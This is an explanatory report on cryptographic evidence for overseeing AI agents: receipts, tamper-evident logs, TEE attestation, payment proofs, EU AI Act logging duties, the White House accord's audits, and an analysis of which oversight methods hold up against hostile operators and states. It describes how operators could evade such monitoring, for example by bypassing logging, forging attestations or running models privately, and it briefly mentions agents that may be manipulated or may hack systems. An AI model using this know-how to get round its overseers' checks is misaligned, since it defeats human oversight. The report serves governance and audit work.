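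*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9 percent of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6 percent ran them on shared access keys. If several agents share a key, the server cannot use it to identify which of them used a permission.

Permissions are harder to check when agents pass work to other agents. OAuth, the common standard for such permissions, handles one handover well. But if a user authorises an agent that passes work to a second agent, which then passes it to a third, the last service in the chain has to confirm that each step stayed within what the user allowed. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking such a chain. In April 2026 they wrote that the AIMS draft left important security questions open, and the draft was still a work in progress in September.

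### Receipts from the service that receives the action

The operator may control the agent, the gateway and the authorisation server, but it usually does not control the outside service the agent deals with, such as an airline, bank or mail provider. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that this service sign a receipt for what it received. The receipt goes to the agent's owner, the person or organisation the agent acts for. The owner may have hired another company as the operator.

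The protocol, called Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent calls a service and presents a token that authorises it to act. The token contains the owner's public encryption key, and the issuer's signature prevents the agent from replacing that key with another.
2. The service carries out or refuses the request. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and the response.
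3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs the result and sends it to a public transparency log.
4. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signature and the inclusion proof, and decrypts the receipt.

In short,

receipt = Sign_service(Encrypt_owner(contents))

Neither the agent nor its operator has the service's signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt. On a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a real log. Each receipt is 467 bytes. An owner could check 100,000 of them in about 32 seconds.

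A receipt exists only if the agent calls a service that issues receipts, so an empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted through services that don't issue them. A dishonest service could also sign a false receipt at the operator's request. Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same action, which makes such a lie harder but does not rule it out.

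The first version of Sello does not guarantee that a search returns every receipt. If the log holds 20 receipts for a token and returns only 10, all 10 will pass every check. To guard against this, owners could download the whole log, require services to use several logs, or have the log sign a statement that its answer is complete.

The biggest obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero. Services would do the work of issuing receipts, but the benefit would go mainly to the owners of agents. Large customers or regulators might increase adoption by requiring receipts for certain actions, such as payments. Only the owner can decrypt the receipts, so a regulator would need the owner's cooperation. It would also need the original messages, because the receipts contain only hashes of them.

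### Receipts that survive a crash

A receipt is of little use if a computer crash erases the record behind it. Beshane's program, which signs receipts for policy decisions, can prevent this by waiting until the record is saved to disk before it replies. The typical delay was about 4 milliseconds with one worker, 16 with four in parallel and 32 with eight. The program writes its records in strict order, so adding workers made each one wait longer without increasing the total, which stayed near 243 decisions per second.

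At that rate, one machine could handle about 21 million decisions a day. An agent that sends emails or makes payments would hardly slow down, because those actions take much longer than 16 milliseconds. The limit would matter for a service that checks every request to a popular model.

The receipts help with completeness in a limited way. Each contains a sequence number and a commitment to the stored record, so a customer who has kept one can demand the matching record later. The program also hashes the exact text of the policy it applies, which fixes the policy version. If a write fails, the program stops instead of leaving a gap in the sequence, and when it restarts, it rejects a log with missing numbers.

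None of this helps if the operator bypasses the program, because an unchecked request gets no number or receipt. An operator that controls the whole machine could also replace the program, its keys and its log together. Beshane therefore claims only that the program can show it committed a decision to disk, not that the receipts prove which model ran.

### Signatures that only the provider can check

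Two large AI providers already attach cryptographic data to their models' output. A customer who builds an agent on Anthropic's Claude sends the conversation back to Anthropic at each step, including some of the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains that customers of its Claude 4 models receive a summary of the reasoning. The full version comes encrypted in a field called "signature", according to AWS's *Thinking encryption*. When the customer returns the reasoning, Anthropic's servers use this field to check that Claude wrote it.

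Despite the name, this may not be a digital signature. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, reports tests that found no sign of one. The data looked more like authenticated encryption, in which whoever has the secret key can read a message and detect changes to it. If so, an auditor would have to ask Anthropic to check the data, whereas anyone can check a digital signature with the public key.

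Google's equivalent also covers the tool calls that its Gemini models request. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request if a required signature is missing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari concludes that both companies' signatures let the provider confirm that a conversation is intact, but do not let third parties verify where it came from. Ansari rated the technology as deployable now based on the provider's use, though a second rater placed it one step lower.

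A regulator could still use these fields with the provider's help, for example to test whether a company had altered its agent's reasoning before handing over a log. The fields would not show which tool calls the harness actually ran, since it may skip calls the model generated or run additional ones.

### Payments with evidence produced in advance

Payments are one of the few areas where companies already sell detailed agent records. Amazon made AgentCore payments, its payment service for agents, generally available in August 2026. The developer sets a spending limit and an expiry time for each session. Before signing a payment, the service checks that it would not take the session's total over the limit, and rejects it if it would (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*). This check runs outside the agent, so a confused or manipulated agent cannot bypass it.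 The check covers only the amount, so a payment within the limit can still go to the wrong recipient.

Solv Labs, a company that builds on this service, adds evidence about why each payment was allowed. Duffy and Shadab, in *Pay with confidence*, a post for Amazon's blog that they wrote with Amazon staff, describe the order of events:

1. Solv Labs' policy engine examines the proposed payment and marks it ALLOW or REVIEW.
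2. Software from another company, ICME Labs, produces a zero-knowledge proof of the policy check. An outsider can verify the proof without seeing the policy or the details of the payment.
3. A program inside an AWS Nitro Enclave, the type of TEE that the Attestable Audits prototype used, signs the record. Its attestation identifies the software that signed.
4. A risk engine gives the payment a risk score.
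5. Only then does AgentCore send the payment, which settles on a blockchain through the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

Solv Labs anchors the record on Base, a public blockchain. The whole process takes less than four seconds, including less than one for the checks. Everything in the final record except the settlement details exists before the money moves, so the operator cannot invent a justification once someone complains about a payment.

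This system comes closer to the Lighter exchange than most AI proposals do, because a proof accompanies the commitment. The proof covers the policy check but not the reason for the purchase. Duffy and Shadab state that the record does not show that the agent's decision was wise, that the other party is solvent or that the policy is correct. They run the two companies that supply the system, and they do not say how many payments it has handled or how often outsiders have checked the evidence. It has handled both payments marked ALLOW and payments marked REVIEW. The code for refusing a payment has passed its unit tests, but they do not report a refusal in live use.

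The evidence also covers only payments that use this process. An agent with access to another wallet could pay without creating any of these records. The blockchain records every payment from a wallet, so an auditor who knows which wallets belong to the operator can look there for payments with no evidence attached.

A blockchain's record of a payment cannot show what the money bought. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) reports a study that counted 136.7 million settlements on the Base blockchain, worth $44.1 million in total, or an average of about 32 cents each. The study found that these totals are little evidence that anyone delivered a service in return. To check delivery, an auditor would need a record from the buyer or the seller.

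## What laws and auditors require as evidence

Companies already sell cryptographic evidence about AI agents, but their customers may not legally need it. The most relevant rules are the EU's AI Act and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Neither requires hardware attestation or a tamper-evident log. They call for records, access and outside audits, and mostly let companies choose the technology.

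| Date | What applies | Who can examine the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act duties for general-purpose models | The European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission may enforce those duties and evaluate models | The Commission and experts it appoints |
| 31 December 2026 | Accord companies hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety team | The auditor and a committee of the board |
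| 31 January 2027 | Accord companies have minimum internal standards for their safety controls | The same |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act logging duty for high-risk uses, such as hiring | National authorities, and in some cases the Commission |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duty for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same |

### The logging duty in the AI Act

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ..." throughout their lifetime. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late.

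Systems put on the market before those dates will have to comply only if the provider later makes significant changes to their design. According to the law firm Cooley, the provider can also keep selling new units of the same type and model. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that hasn't changed and keeps no logs. Older systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

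According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must record events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying when the system may pose a risk, or when someone has substantially modified it,
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale,
- helping the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation.

The Act doesn't specify which data to record for these purposes, as aai-institute points out in its engineering guidance. The Act sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place.

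Article 12 does not mention hashes, signatures, ledgers or trusted hardware, and it does not rule out an ordinary database that the operator can edit. But sellers present cryptography as the way to comply. For example, Tensortrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* offers "immutable audit traces" with hash chains and Merkle roots. Such a product may help a company comply, but a much simpler one might too.

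Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have cybersecurity appropriate to their risks. A TEE could be part of that protection, but the article does not require one. The missing standards could still require more specific measures. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the postponement should give the EU's standards committee time to publish them.

### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model, including how much computing power they used, and give the records to the Commission on request. They must also publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

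Ansari points out that the Act's threshold for presuming a systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP of training, doesn't count the computing used to run a model. A developer could therefore stay below it and get better results by letting the model work longer on each answer. However, according to its guidance, the European Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities, number of users or access to tools.

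Since August 2026, the provision in Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* has allowed the Commission to evaluate a model if the provider's documents are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a software connection to the model) or to the source code. The request must state its legal basis, reasons and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

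CMS, another law firm, says a draft of the detailed rules also mentioned access to model weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. The final rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They also cover the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information.

This direct access makes some cryptographic evidence less necessary, because the Commission's experts can run their own tests instead of relying on a proof of the provider's tests. But a dishonest provider could give them a different model from the one it sells. An attested evaluation could help by linking the tested model to the one that answers customers.

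The Commission can also act on what it finds. A recital of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, lists possible measures, from reducing a model's risks to withdrawing or recalling it.

The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, further powers over AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. It can fine such a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests, and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. Hash chains cannot show that a log is complete, but the threat of a fine gives the company a reason not to leave things out.

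### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
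2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The original text had no dates, but in December the White House published the deadlines in the table above, along with a commitment to announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by the end of the year. The companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

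The auditor assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). An attestation that a guardrail ran could help with this, but the auditor would still have to find out how often the guardrail misses something and whether staff respond to its alarms.

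Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what counts as independence. She says two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that excludes the biggest risks. Another auditor makes a similar case for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Both work for firms that could gain business from stricter requirements, but they are right about the gap, since the clause on auditors requires only that they be independent and external.

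### How an assurance engagement works

Accountants have a general standard for checking claims other than financial statements, the International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (ISAE 3000). The accord does not require auditors to use it, but it shows what a careful audit would involve. Suppose a developer claims that its monitor screened every session of its internal coding agents in the first three months of 2027. An engagement would go roughly as follows:

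1. An independent practitioner and the developer settle the criteria, such as what counts as a session and what the monitor has to check.
2. Before accepting the work, the practitioner confirms that the criteria are suitable and that the necessary evidence will be available.
3. The practitioner picks entries from the monitor's log and looks for evidence that those sessions took place. Auditors call this testing for occurrence.
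4. The practitioner then works in the other direction, picking sessions from a separate source, such as computing bills, and looking for them in the log. This tests for completeness.
5. The practitioner decides whether any errors are material, meaning serious enough to affect the people relying on the claim.
6. A written report gives the conclusion. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner states that the claim is fairly presented. With limited assurance, which takes less work, the practitioner states only that nothing came up to suggest otherwise.

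The rules for an auditable claim about an agent are partly based on steps 1 and 2, but Zhao and colleagues stress that their verdicts are not assurance opinions. The rules do not cover sampling, materiality or the auditor's independence, so a firm could meet all of them and still need a professional auditor.

A cryptographic record could replace some of the work in such an engagement and support other parts:

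| Auditor's question | What a cryptographic record contributes | What the auditor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the log since a certain date? | An answer, if an outsider has kept the root | Get the root and the public key independently of the operator |
| Did a report exist by a certain date? | An answer, if the operator anchored its hash | Confirm that the report is the relevant one |
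| Did a recorded event happen? | Support, such as a receipt from another company | Judge whether the source is reliable |
| Does the log include every event? | Support, if an independent record exists | Find that record and compare the two |
| Are the criteria suitable? | Nothing | Judge them |
| Do the errors matter? | Nothing | Judge them |

Auditors usually test a sample because checking each record by hand takes too long. Beshane measured about 4 microseconds to check that one record belongs to a sealed batch, so software could check 100,000 records in less than half a second. Auditors would no longer need to sample for alterations, but they would still have to sample sessions to see whether the monitor screened them properly.

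Auditors are starting to combine security audits with technical testing of AI. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the American accountants' association, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It pairs SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

### Draft standards from NIST and the IETF

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, is drafting guidance on the documents an auditor might ask for, and two relevant texts were initial public drafts in September 2026. One of them, NIST AI 300-1, covers how to document datasets and models but leaves complete AI systems to future work. An auditor who followed it could learn a lot about a model but very little about an agent's tools or approval process. In one comment to NIST, Zhao proposes documenting tool descriptions together with the model.

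The other draft, NIST AI 200-2, covers evaluation and warns that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets", a caution that also applies to attested test scores. Zhao also asked NIST to have evaluation records name exactly what the evaluators tested.

The IETF's AIMS draft on agent identity contains the clearest requirement for cryptographic records: "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". This applies to software that claims to follow the draft, but creates no legal duty. Under the draft, each organisation decides what its agents may do and how to assess compliance. SCITT, the IETF's architecture for signed statements, is further along but also voluntary. A regulator or a customer could make either one binding by writing it into a rule or a contract.

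### One logging duty in detail

Suppose the police use facial recognition to look for a missing person at a railway station. Article 12 requires the system's log to record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input behind each match and who verified the result. If the police deposited the log's Merkle root with an outside body, a court could later check whether anyone had altered the entries since then.

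| Part of the duty | What a sealed log can show | What people must find out or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recording | The entries have not changed since sealing | Whether the system failed to record some events |
| Time of each use | The recorded start and end | Whether the clock was right |
| Database searched | The hash of that version | Whether it was the right database |
| Input that led to a match | The image has not changed | Whether the match was correct |
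| People who verified the result | Whose accounts confirmed it | Whether they really compared the faces |
| Events relevant to risk | The events the provider chose to record | Whether it chose the right ones |
| Substantial modification | The hash of the software or model changed | Whether the change was substantial |

The middle column depends on accurate entries. Beshane's prototype, for example, does not check that the identities and times it receives from other software are true before sealing them.

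The row on verification also involves a separate duty under Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system, including by understanding its limits and resisting automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A log of an officer confirming 60 matches in one minute would suggest careless checks, but a log of one match a minute would not prove that the officer looked closely. Beshane therefore says that logging can support human oversight but does not satisfy the duty by itself.

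### Permanent records and the deletion of personal data

The facial recognition log contains a person's image and the identities of the officers who checked it. These are personal data, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have such data deleted in certain circumstances. A blockchain that keeps every entry forever makes deletion very difficult.

The conflict usually arises after the legal obligation to keep the data ends, because the right to deletion does not apply while a company needs the data to meet that obligation. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, as BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes in describing the company's own preparations. Once no law requires the data and the operator has no other valid reason to keep it, the operator must be able to delete it.

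Posting hashes instead of the data helps if the operator adds a secret random number to guessable data before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could recover a date of birth by hashing each of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century. If the operator later deletes both the personal data and the random number, outsiders cannot realistically connect the remaining hash to anyone.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. The Board advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles. Under the guidelines, hashed personal data generally remains personal data, so an operator cannot avoid the GDPR simply by hashing a name.

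An operator can delete one record from a Merkle tree and still let auditors verify the others. In the eight-record tree described earlier, the operator could delete r3 and keep its hash, h3. An auditor could still verify r4, because that proof needs only h3, h12 and h5678. But nobody could read r3 again, and its hash would not show whether the operator deleted it to respect someone's rights or to hide a mistake. The auditor would need separate evidence of the reason, such as the person's request or the retention rule that applied.

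## Where the operator and its suppliers must still be trusted

Besides deleting records, an operator keeps several other powers after settlement. The table shows what would usually happen if it misused them.

| Power | Example of misuse | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the inputs | The operator logs an approval that nobody gave, or leaves out an action | Missed, unless someone else's record contradicts the log |
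| Holding the signing keys | It signs a false entry, or shows two verifiers different logs | The false entry is missed; the different logs are detected later if witnesses compare roots |
| Updating the software | It replaces an approved program with one that skips a safety filter | Prevented if users' devices reject unapproved software; detected later if a verifier checks attestations; otherwise missed |
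| Withholding the data | It does not produce the report behind a hash | Detected when a verifier asks, though refusal looks the same as loss; prevented if a regulator already has a copy |
| Delaying or stopping the service | It switches off a machine before a check | Detected if an attestation was due by a fixed time; not prevented |

No technical method can stop an operator from switching off its own machines. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's confidential virtual machines, says that no design can guarantee availability "against an adversary who controls the power switch". The verifier can only set a deadline and treat a missing response as a failed check. False inputs are harder to deal with because nothing is obviously missing.

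Rollup operators have similar powers. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) examined the risks this poses to users' money, using L2BEAT's data on 129 projects and a set of incidents from 2022 to 2025. It covered the timing of upgrades, where projects keep their data and whether users can force a transaction through. An AI scheme would have to limit the same powers, but it usually wouldn't have a contract that automatically rejects invalid updates.

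### The chip maker's keys

An operator with an ordinary signing key can sign anything. If software inside a TEE creates the key and never releases it, the operator can sign only what that software allows. But the verifier must then trust the chip maker, whose certificates are the only way to tell a real TEE from a program that imitates one.

As in the WhatsApp example, AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the keys of individual chips. Asad and colleagues add that each family of processors has its own intermediate key.

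The damage from a theft depends on which key the thief has. Someone with one chip's fused secret could forge attestations from that chip for any firmware version. Someone with the intermediate key could certify a nonexistent chip in that key's chip family, and every verifier that trusts AMD would accept it as genuine. Someone with the root key could do the same for all families.

One stolen signing key can undermine millions of attestations, including those from honest operators, because genuine and forged reports would look the same. AMD could revoke the key, but revoking an intermediate key would also invalidate the certificates of every genuine chip in the family. Reports that operators anchored before the theft would keep their value only if someone could establish when the theft happened.

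Gloria Z considers the origin of these keys the hardest part of TEEs to accept. Anyone who can certify a key could vouch for software that never ran, even without a chip. A weaker version of this has already happened. Asad and colleagues report that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which was enough to forge attestations. They exploited flaws in the firmware rather than in the method of deriving keys, but a verifier depends on both. AMD has patched the weakness that gave them access.

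*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that the technical design also cannot rule out a chip maker and a spy agency working together to produce valid attestations. They might not be able to read the data in a TEE that was already running, but they could add a fake one to a network. In a private chat service, a fake TEE harms users only if it receives their messages, but in a compliance scheme the false attestation is harmful in itself because the regulator relies on it as evidence.

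*Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential AI audits, argues that AMD's and Intel's closed lowest layers of software are less of a concern because they are the same for every user of the hardware, so an operator cannot alter them to target one victim. The paper assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker have too little incentive to conspire against the user.

Trusting the chip maker is reasonable for most commercial audits, because a chip maker that helped one customer fake a safety test would risk its reputation with all the others. However, a government might be able to order a company in its territory to cooperate. Gloria Z says it would probably be unacceptable for an AI treaty to rely only on chip makers from one country.

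### Attestation services and cloud hosts

Verifiers also depend on the services that help them check attestations. AMD runs an online service that supplies certificates and lists of revoked keys. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to keep their own copy of AMD's root certificate, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a fake one.

Some customers delegate the whole check. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Intel Trust Authority, a service that can verify Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs together. The service is independent of the cloud companies but belongs to Intel, so a regulator that used it would trust Intel both to certify the chip and to judge the evidence. An error in the service could also affect every customer that relied on its verdicts.

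In its design, AMD treats the cloud host as an attacker when it runs the hypervisor, but trusts it not to attack the chips physically. Usually the same company runs the hypervisor and has physical control of the chips. AMD has started to reduce this reliance on trust with a start-up check against one class of memory attack, and attestations now report whether the check finished.

AMD also offers cloud companies keys that do not reveal which chip signed a report. Asad and colleagues say these keys give the same assurance that the hardware is genuine. But a verifier doing compute accounting would have to require keys that identify each chip in order to match the attestations to its inventory.

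### Ways to divide the trust

Several methods would stop one company from having so much control, though they are at different stages:

| Method | What it protects against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from several makers | A flaw in one maker's chips, or dishonesty by that maker | In use for recovering encryption keys; proposed for wider use |
| Extra identity certificates | Forgery with the maker's keys | Specification written; adoption at an early stage |
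| Keys split among several holders | Misuse by one holder | In use on blockchains |
| Independent log witnesses | Different logs for different verifiers | In use, but there are still few witnesses |
| Open chip designs | Hidden flaws in the parts that are open | One design on sale in laptops; another planned for server chips |
| Physical inspection | Tampering and missing chips | Usable now, but not continuous |

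*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* presents SVR3, which protects the backup keys of an encrypted messaging service's users. It divides trust among several types of TEE run by different cloud companies, so a flaw in one type does not expose everyone's keys. Recovering a key takes little computation, but running a large AI model on several makers' chips would multiply the cost, and each complete copy would be another place thieves could steal the weights from.

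*TeeDAO* (2026) proposes a more general system that would keep data confidential even if attackers broke some of its TEEs. Past attacks on Intel's and AMD's TEEs exploited different weaknesses, so one flaw is less likely to defeat both. The paper lists TEEs from Intel, AMD, Arm, IBM and China's Hygon, so rival states could each include a processor maker they trust. They would have less choice of GPUs, and all the confidential GPUs in the speed tests described earlier came from NVIDIA.

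Another approach is to add identities issued by parties other than the chip maker. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-hardware group that hosts Caliptra, describes a specification that lets data-centre operators and their tenants issue their own certificates for chips. Each certificate covers a new key, which the chip links to its existing identity and the state of its software. If a regulator could issue such certificates, it could limit them to chips that its inspectors had examined. A forger with the manufacturer's key would then still lack the regulator's certificate. But the regulator would have to trust the manufacturer's identity for the chip at least once, when it issued the certificate.

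Splitting a key among several holders involves a trade-off. If any t of n holders can act together, the number of honest holders needed to stop them is

n − t + 1

L2BEAT's *The Risk Rosette Framework* uses this formula for committees that confirm a rollup's data is available. The formula also applies to the group that can cut the Lighter exchange's upgrade delay to zero. Any four of its seven members can do this, so it takes four honest members to prevent it. If the threshold were six, two honest members would be enough, but two uncooperative ones could also block an urgent security fix.

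### Open chip designs

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small part of a device that checks the first software to load and protects the device's secret keys. Outsiders can examine the designs for mistakes or hidden functions, which they cannot do with most security chips.

Customers can already buy the OpenTitan chip or have the design manufactured themselves. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebook laptops contained the first version, made by Nuvoton, and that Google expected to use OpenTitan in its data centres later that year. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes the research institute Fraunhofer AISEC's work with Google and the non-profit lowRISC to test the finished chip in the laboratory for weaknesses and find ways to strengthen it.

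Caliptra is security hardware meant to be built into larger data-centre chips. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. Bryankel (2025) says in *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post, that the project publishes its code, documents and test results with every release, and that independent firms check the design mathematically. According to the CHIPS Alliance, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server products. Its adoption would let verifiers inspect the design of some of the security hardware they currently have to take on trust.

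Using Caliptra would still leave most of the chip closed. It has about 1.64 million logic gates (basic switching circuits). Even at ten transistors per gate, it would have about 16 million transistors, or 0.02 percent of the 80 billion in an H100 GPU. Caliptra matters more than its size suggests because it handles the chip's identity, but the memory encryption and isolation also have to work.

An open design does not prove that the factory followed it. Nobody can check a finished chip against its design as exactly as L2BEAT checked Lighter's contracts against their source code. An auditor could visit the factory, but Gloria Z notes that others would then have to trust the auditor. The manufacturer may still create the keys, too. One alternative is a physically unclonable function, which derives a chip's identity from tiny random differences from manufacturing, but somebody would still have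 to record which identities belong to genuine chips.

Inspection can add to these methods even if it doesn't make cheating impossible. In the survey of hardware methods, Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear sites. An operator might open a sealed chip, but it would risk an inspector noticing. This standard suits a treaty whose members will respond to a broken seal, but it gives less protection if the operator can replace the equipment before anyone arrives.

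### Twenty methods and twelve opponents

In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari tested how far such methods would work against different opponents when AI models are in use, not in training. Ansari began with 27 candidates and kept those with at least one academic source and relevant evidence from AI companies' documents, even if that evidence was that a feature was missing. Merging similar methods left 20: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement.

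The company evidence came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari used keyword searches to check that the documents described each feature but did not read them in full. The study rated 15 methods as currently deployable, two as near-term, two as requiring research and one as speculative.

"Currently deployable" means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology. Reporting evaluation results counts, for example, although none of the four companies offers cryptographic proof of them. TEE attestation is one of the near-term methods. Cloud companies already rent out the necessary machines, but none of the four offers attestation through its ordinary AI service. Ansari thinks adding it would be the cheapest single improvement.

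Ansari rated every method against 12 opponents, one for each combination of three capability levels and four roles: the model's developer, the deployer who runs it, a user, and someone who retrains it. Thirteen methods were adequate against a user with low capability, six against a more capable user, and three against a highly capable one. None was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model, though three gave partial protection and the other 17 were inadequate.

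Most of the methods fail against a state because they work through a commercial platform that measures use, filters answers or suspends accounts, and a state can run models on its own computers instead. Ansari gives partial credit to three methods: TEE attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits. A state could not easily forge attestations or signed tool calls, but it might compromise the keys behind them. Rate limits get partial credit because a deployer needs a platform to reach commercial scale, which is less convincing for a state with large data centres of its own.

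This study rates some methods poorly because products are lacking, not because the methods are weak. For example, it rates zero-knowledge proofs as inadequate because AI providers do not yet offer them, so wider use would improve their rating.

A second engineer checked the readiness ratings for seven randomly chosen methods without seeing Ansari's. The two agreed on five and differed by one step on the others. Ansari reports Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

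κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement was 5/7, or 0.714, and the chance agreement implied by their ratings was 0.388. This gives

κ = (0.714 − 0.388) / (1 − 0.388) ≈ 0.53

which is moderate agreement. A version that penalises small disagreements less gives 0.74, which counts as substantial. Ansari had chosen that version in advance but warns that changing a single rating would move it by about 0.13.

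Only one person rated the methods against the 12 opponents, so the finding about states rests on that person's judgement. The finding is still more reliable than many of the individual ratings, because it follows mainly from a state's ability to avoid commercial platforms altogether.

### Commercial demand and hostile states

Demand for private AI services already pays for much of what a regulator needs, which is a reason for optimism. Gloria Z expects years of testing to fix many of the known security problems. Gloria Z also notes that parties that distrust each other already share open encryption methods and operating systems, and hopes security hardware will develop the same way.

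Sceptics can reply that outsiders still cannot audit most of the hardware, and that a state is a much harder opponent than a dishonest cloud company. A state may have a large intelligence service, influence over chip makers, and access to the machines before inspectors arrive.

Gloria Z takes both arguments seriously and remains hopeful, but acknowledges that companies gain little from defending against such extreme opponents. Neglect could also weaken a commercial system. If staff ignore a revoked key or postpone an update, an attacker may not need to break the chip.

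Commercial demand is therefore a good reason to expect tools for supervising companies within one country, where a regulator can also question staff and impose fines, but a much weaker reason to expect evidence that rival states would accept. Ansari concludes that no method for models in use can close this gap on its own, and that states would also need controls on hardware and exports.

### What could replace an exit

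Customers can leave the Lighter exchange if it fails because, according to L2BEAT, the operator doesn't control the data, the contract that checks proofs or the clock that starts the exit. Upgrades are the weak point. The contracts can change instantly, so L2BEAT lists Lighter's exit window as none. *The Risk Rosette Framework* defines this window as the upgrade delay minus the time users need to leave. It would be seven days if Lighter's normal 21-day delay always applied, since customers must wait 14 days before they can freeze the exchange.

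The nearest equivalent for an AI customer is to switch providers and take copies of its records. This protects the customer's business, but the old model keeps running. The people it might harm may never have been the provider's customers and so have nothing to withdraw.

A state that loses confidence in a treaty partner could leave the treaty and resume its own AI development, but that would not undo a secret training run. Gloria Z notes that a model is essentially a collection of numbers, easy to copy and move across borders, so even seizing the original computers might not recover it.

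The closest technical counterpart to Lighter's exit clock is a licence that expires. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks on a chip hold an allowance of computing that runs down with use. If the regulator stopped renewing the licence, the chip would stop working whether or not the operator cooperated. The design would need up to 400 million transistors (10,000 blocks of at most 40,000 each), about 0.5 percent of the number in an H100. No working prototype exists. Whoever held the licensing keys could shut down whole data centres, so the keys would need the same protection against theft and misuse as the chip makers' keys.
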